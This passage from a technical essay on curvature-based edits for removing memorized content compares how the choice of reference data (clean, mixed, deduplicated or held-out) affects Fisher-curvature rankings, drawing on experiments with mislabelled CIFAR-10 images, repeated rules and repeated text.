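The sample's composition may also differ from that of the training data. Merullo and colleagues describe their source as "Dolmino/OLMo mixtures" without giving proportions. Dolmino, the collection used for the three shorter runs, is weighted towards high-quality web pages, academic papers, instructions and mathematics. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that reproduces the composition of these data, a set of mostly synthetic math texts makes up 20.8% of the 50-billion-token version. The same texts make up less than 1% of everything the model trained on.

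The proportions affect how to interpret the edit's damage to arithmetic. If most of the sample came from Dolmino, as much as a fifth of it was math, and the low ranking of the weights that arithmetic needs would be hard to explain by a shortage of math in the reference data. The ranking would fit better with the suggestion by Merullo and colleagues that precise calculations use narrow directions of their own, since each particular sum is rare even in data with many sums.

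It is also unclear whether the sample included the memorized test passages. According to Goodfire's explainer, the corpus test set was used to compute the curvature statistics, but the famous quotations were not. The paper mentions only the general sample. If the explainer is right, each corpus test passage had the same weight as a text with about 200,000 copies in training, because one appearance in the sample counts for that many.

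The edit still stopped the model from reciting nearly all of these passages, so this much weight would not have been enough to protect them. The model could still recite a larger share of the quotations, which were supposedly absent from the sample, though the test for those was much shorter. This would be mild evidence against copies having a strong effect on rank at any realistic count. It would not distinguish dilution from saturation, because a passage that the model predicts with near certainty adds little gradient wherever it appears.

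### Wrong labels and random images

Bernstein and colleagues compared two sets of reference data on the same network. They trained a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the training labels to random wrong classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training labels, including the wrong ones.

The researchers then computed each layer's exact Fisher matrix twice, first from correctly labelled images only and then from a sample of the whole training set. Both times, they measured how accuracy recovered as they kept more of the sharpest directions. For the mislabelled images, they recorded how often the network gave the memorized wrong label and how often it gave the true one.

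The Fisher matrix uses the model's own predictions as labels, so the wrong labels never enter the calculation directly. The two versions differ only in which images they include. On a mislabelled image, the network gives the wrong class a high probability, and the Fisher matrix measures which weights that probability depends on.

The table shows the results next to those for the network that memorized random images. For that network, the researchers used the full training set as reference data.

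| Memorized content | Weights edited | Reference data without memorized images | Reference data with memorized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | First layer | Partial separation | Partial separation |
| Wrong labels | Third layer from the end | Clear separation | Weaker separation |
| Wrong labels | All layers together | Clear separation | No clear separation |
| Random images | First layer | Not reported | Clear separation |
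| Random images | Last layer | Not reported | No separation |

With clean reference data, accuracy on ordinary images in the third layer from the end peaked before the network had recovered all its memorized wrong labels. The network also gave the true class for many mislabelled images, at a rate well above chance. When mislabelled images were added to the reference data, the accuracy curves moved closer together.

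To analyze all layers together, the researchers combined the layers' Fisher matrices and ignored interactions between layers. With clean reference data, the sharpest directions supported the real classification task, and the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels it had learned. With the full mixture as reference data, the same procedure no longer separated the real task from the wrong labels. They conclude that the mixing arises in particular layers rather than in every one.

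The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking of two directions by curvature. Suppose a memorization direction, which helps the network hold many wrong labels, has a curvature of 5 on every mislabelled image and 0 on the rest, while a general direction has a curvature of 0.4 on every image. On clean data, the general direction ranks higher, with an average curvature of 0.4 compared with 0. When 10% of the images are mislabelled, the memorization direction ranks higher because its average rises to 0.5 while the general direction's stays at 0.4.

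The reversal depends on mislabelled images sharing a direction. If each of 5,000 mislabelled images among 50,000 had its own direction with a curvature of 5, each direction would have an aggregate curvature of only 0.0001, and adding these images to the reference data would hardly matter. The weaker separation that Bernstein and colleagues found therefore suggests that memorized wrong labels rely partly on shared directions, which the simplest form of the dilution argument does not predict.

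Their experiments on single images complicate this. After they deleted the nine sharpest directions of one mislabelled image, the network still gave 99.8% of the memorized wrong labels. Deleting those of a random image had done far more damage to the random images as a group. Wrong labels may share many weak directions rather than a few sharp ones, or the mixing may come from directions shared by mislabelled and ordinary images.

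Including memorized examples in the reference data does not always prevent separation. The reference data for the random-image network contained all 500 random images, and the first layer still separated them well. These images made up 1% of the training set, compared with 10% for the mislabelled images. They also contained no shapes or objects, although each one's pixel statistics matched those of a real class, so the first layer could plausibly treat them differently from photographs. Because the experiments changed both the share and the kind of content, the effect of share is unknown. Varying the number of random images from 50 to 5,000 while keeping the same photographs would help isolate it.

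The vision experiment by Merullo and colleagues falls between these cases. If their 10,000 reference images were drawn at random, about 1,000 should have had wrong labels. The edit still removed most of the memorized labels, but they chose which blocks to edit by comparing the results layer by layer, which would tend to exclude layers where the two kinds of content mix.

### What participation ratios leave out

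To see which group of images contributed to each direction's curvature, Bernstein and colleagues also calculated restricted participation ratios, in which only one group counts in the numerator:

Ψ(group) = (Σ *c*ᵢ over the group)² / (*n* Σ *c*ᵢ² over all images)

The restricted ratios do not add up to the full ratio, because the sum over images is squared. If 10% of images have wrong labels and every image contributes equally, the full ratio is 1, the ratio for correctly labelled images is 0.81 and the ratio for mislabelled images is 0.01. So a large gap between the two groups' ratios is normal. Separation would appear as a change in that gap along the spectrum.

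The gap changed for random images, but for wrong labels it stayed constant across the whole first-layer spectrum. Keeping only the sharpest first-layer directions still affected the two groups differently, although a constant gap would suggest that no cut-off in that layer could separate them.

One possible explanation is that deletion is too large a change for curvature to predict its effect. Predicting a true class may require only a few strong directions, because thousands of similar images support it. Recalling a memorized exception may require those directions and many weak ones, and may fail when any substantial part of them is deleted. Mislabelled and ordinary images could then contribute to every direction in the same proportion and still differ in how much can be deleted before the model's predictions for them change.

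The same could happen with repeated text. A repeated passage might contribute to the whole spectrum in the same proportion as ordinary prose and still be the first text a model loses when the flat directions are removed.

### Rules that occur again and again

Bernstein and colleagues come closer to testing repetition, because they trained a small transformer on the same *M* linear rules throughout.

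On average across 16 trained models, memory of the rules still depended on low-curvature directions in one feed-forward layer. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that many copies always push memorized content into the highest-curvature directions.

The result is not a strong constraint on how sharply each rule was memorized, because the general mechanism for inferring rules has *M* times the share of any single rule, where *M* is the number of rules. If a direction for one rule has curvature *h* on that rule's prompts, and a general direction has curvature *g* on all prompts, the general direction ranks higher unless *h* is more than *M* times *g*. The result may only mean that the memory of each rule was not that sharp. The constraint is still meaningful when *M* is small. With 10 rules, a memory less than ten times as sharp as the general mechanism would rank below it, but a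 memory 50 times as sharp, like the earlier toy passage relative to the shared direction, would rank above it.

Bernstein and colleagues do not state whether they computed the Fisher matrix from prompts with the memorized rules or with new ones. If they used new rules, a direction that serves only one memorized rule would have little or no curvature no matter how often that rule appeared in training, and the result would not test the effect of repetition.

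Saturation is a less likely explanation, because models that predict numbers usually train with squared error, which does not cause it.

One explanation would count against the multiplicity prediction. The model may have stored the rules as a set, with a single mechanism that compares the pairs in a prompt with all known rules and picks the best match. Every training prompt would then use that mechanism, so its share would be 100% instead of 1/*M*. If the mechanism still had low curvature on those prompts, a large share would not have been enough to move memorized content up the spectrum.

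In the other layers, the same deletion harmed both memorized and new rules, so we have no evidence that memory of the rules occupies only the flat end in those layers.

A more direct test would give the rules unequal frequencies. If one rule supplied half of the prompts and the others shared the rest, the multiplicity prediction is that the common rule would rank higher and survive the deletion of more directions. The model is small enough that this test would take little compute. Researchers could measure the Fisher matrix on both the unequal mixture and an equal one to see how much of any difference comes from the averaging.

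### Raw, deduplicated and held-out reference data

Researchers studying repeated text could measure a language model's curvature on the raw corpus, on a deduplicated corpus that keeps one copy of each text, or on a corpus without the repeated text. Curvature on the raw corpus measures how sensitive the training loss is to a direction, with every copy counted. Curvature on the deduplicated corpus measures how widely distinct texts use the direction. Removing the repeated text shows whether any other text uses it.

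The table applies these choices to a passage with 4,000 copies among a million examples, assuming no other text has duplicates. The numbers are calculated from the formulas for exact curvature, not measured.

| Passage | Raw corpus | One copy kept | Passage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own direction, *h* = 50 | 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Own direction, saturated to *h* = 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00000001 | 0 |
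| Direction shared with other text, *h* = 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If repetition itself raises a passage in the spectrum, the passage's curvature should fall sharply when researchers remove the extra copies from the reference data. A saturated passage with its own direction would stay near the bottom whether the reference data contain all of its copies, one copy or none. A passage that shares its direction with ordinary text would keep a high rank even when the reference data do not contain it. These comparisons all use the same model, so they would not require retraining.

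A small random sample of the raw corpus does not reproduce the results in the raw column. Most repeated passages are missing from the sample, so for each of those it acts like the corpus with that passage removed. If a passage appears in the sample once, the sample acts more like a small deduplicated corpus and gives the passage far more weight than it had in training. The measurements by Merullo and colleagues are therefore mainly evidence about whether memorized text shares directions with other text.

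Deduplication also depends on what counts as a copy. DCLM-Baseline had already been deduplicated with a Bloom filter, which flags text that has probably appeared before. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes the dataset, reports that MinHash, a method for finding documents with similar wording, would still remove 85% of it. Tokpanov and colleagues likewise found about 80% internal duplicates. One of their examples is a biography of the band Rome that appears on several websites with small changes and different surrounding text.

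If the reference data exclude the exact passage but keep near-copies of it, the shared wording retains much of its curvature. The passage may then look entangled with general text when it is actually entangled with its near-copies. Removing every near-copy avoids this, but if near-copies are defined too loosely, removing them also removes ordinary text on the same subject. Researchers could report curvature at several similarity thresholds to show where the result changes.

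Removing a passage from the reference data leaves the model unchanged and lets us measure what else uses its weights, whereas removing it from the training data produces a different model and shows what the original learned from the passage. A theorem by Sule and colleagues covers removal from the training data. It bounds how much including an image in training affects a diffusion model's chance of generating it, using the curvature at that image in a model trained without it. This curvature is in the pixels, so the bound does not apply to directions in the weights.

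Experiments by Sule and colleagues also show why it helps to compare two reference sets. As their models began to memorize, input curvature on held-out images reached a minimum and then rose, while the loss on those images kept falling. They propose stopping training when the gap between training and held-out curvature becomes too large relative to curvature on the training data. Weight curvature could be compared in a similar way, using inserted passages and matched passages that the model never saw.

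When someone edits a model, the reference data can represent what they want to keep. *CurvDelta* (2026), a method for adding or removing knowledge, measures the K-FAC curvature of a preservation loss. It then restricts changes to directions built from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues in both K-FAC matrices. If the curvature in each of these directions is at most κ, the estimated effect on the preservation loss is at most κ/2 times the squared size of the change.

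The same idea could protect chosen text, such as a constitution or a well-known poem, during the curvature edit. Adding many copies of the text to the reference data would raise its weight without retraining the model. Because of saturation, text that the model already predicts with near certainty might get less protection than the added weight suggests.
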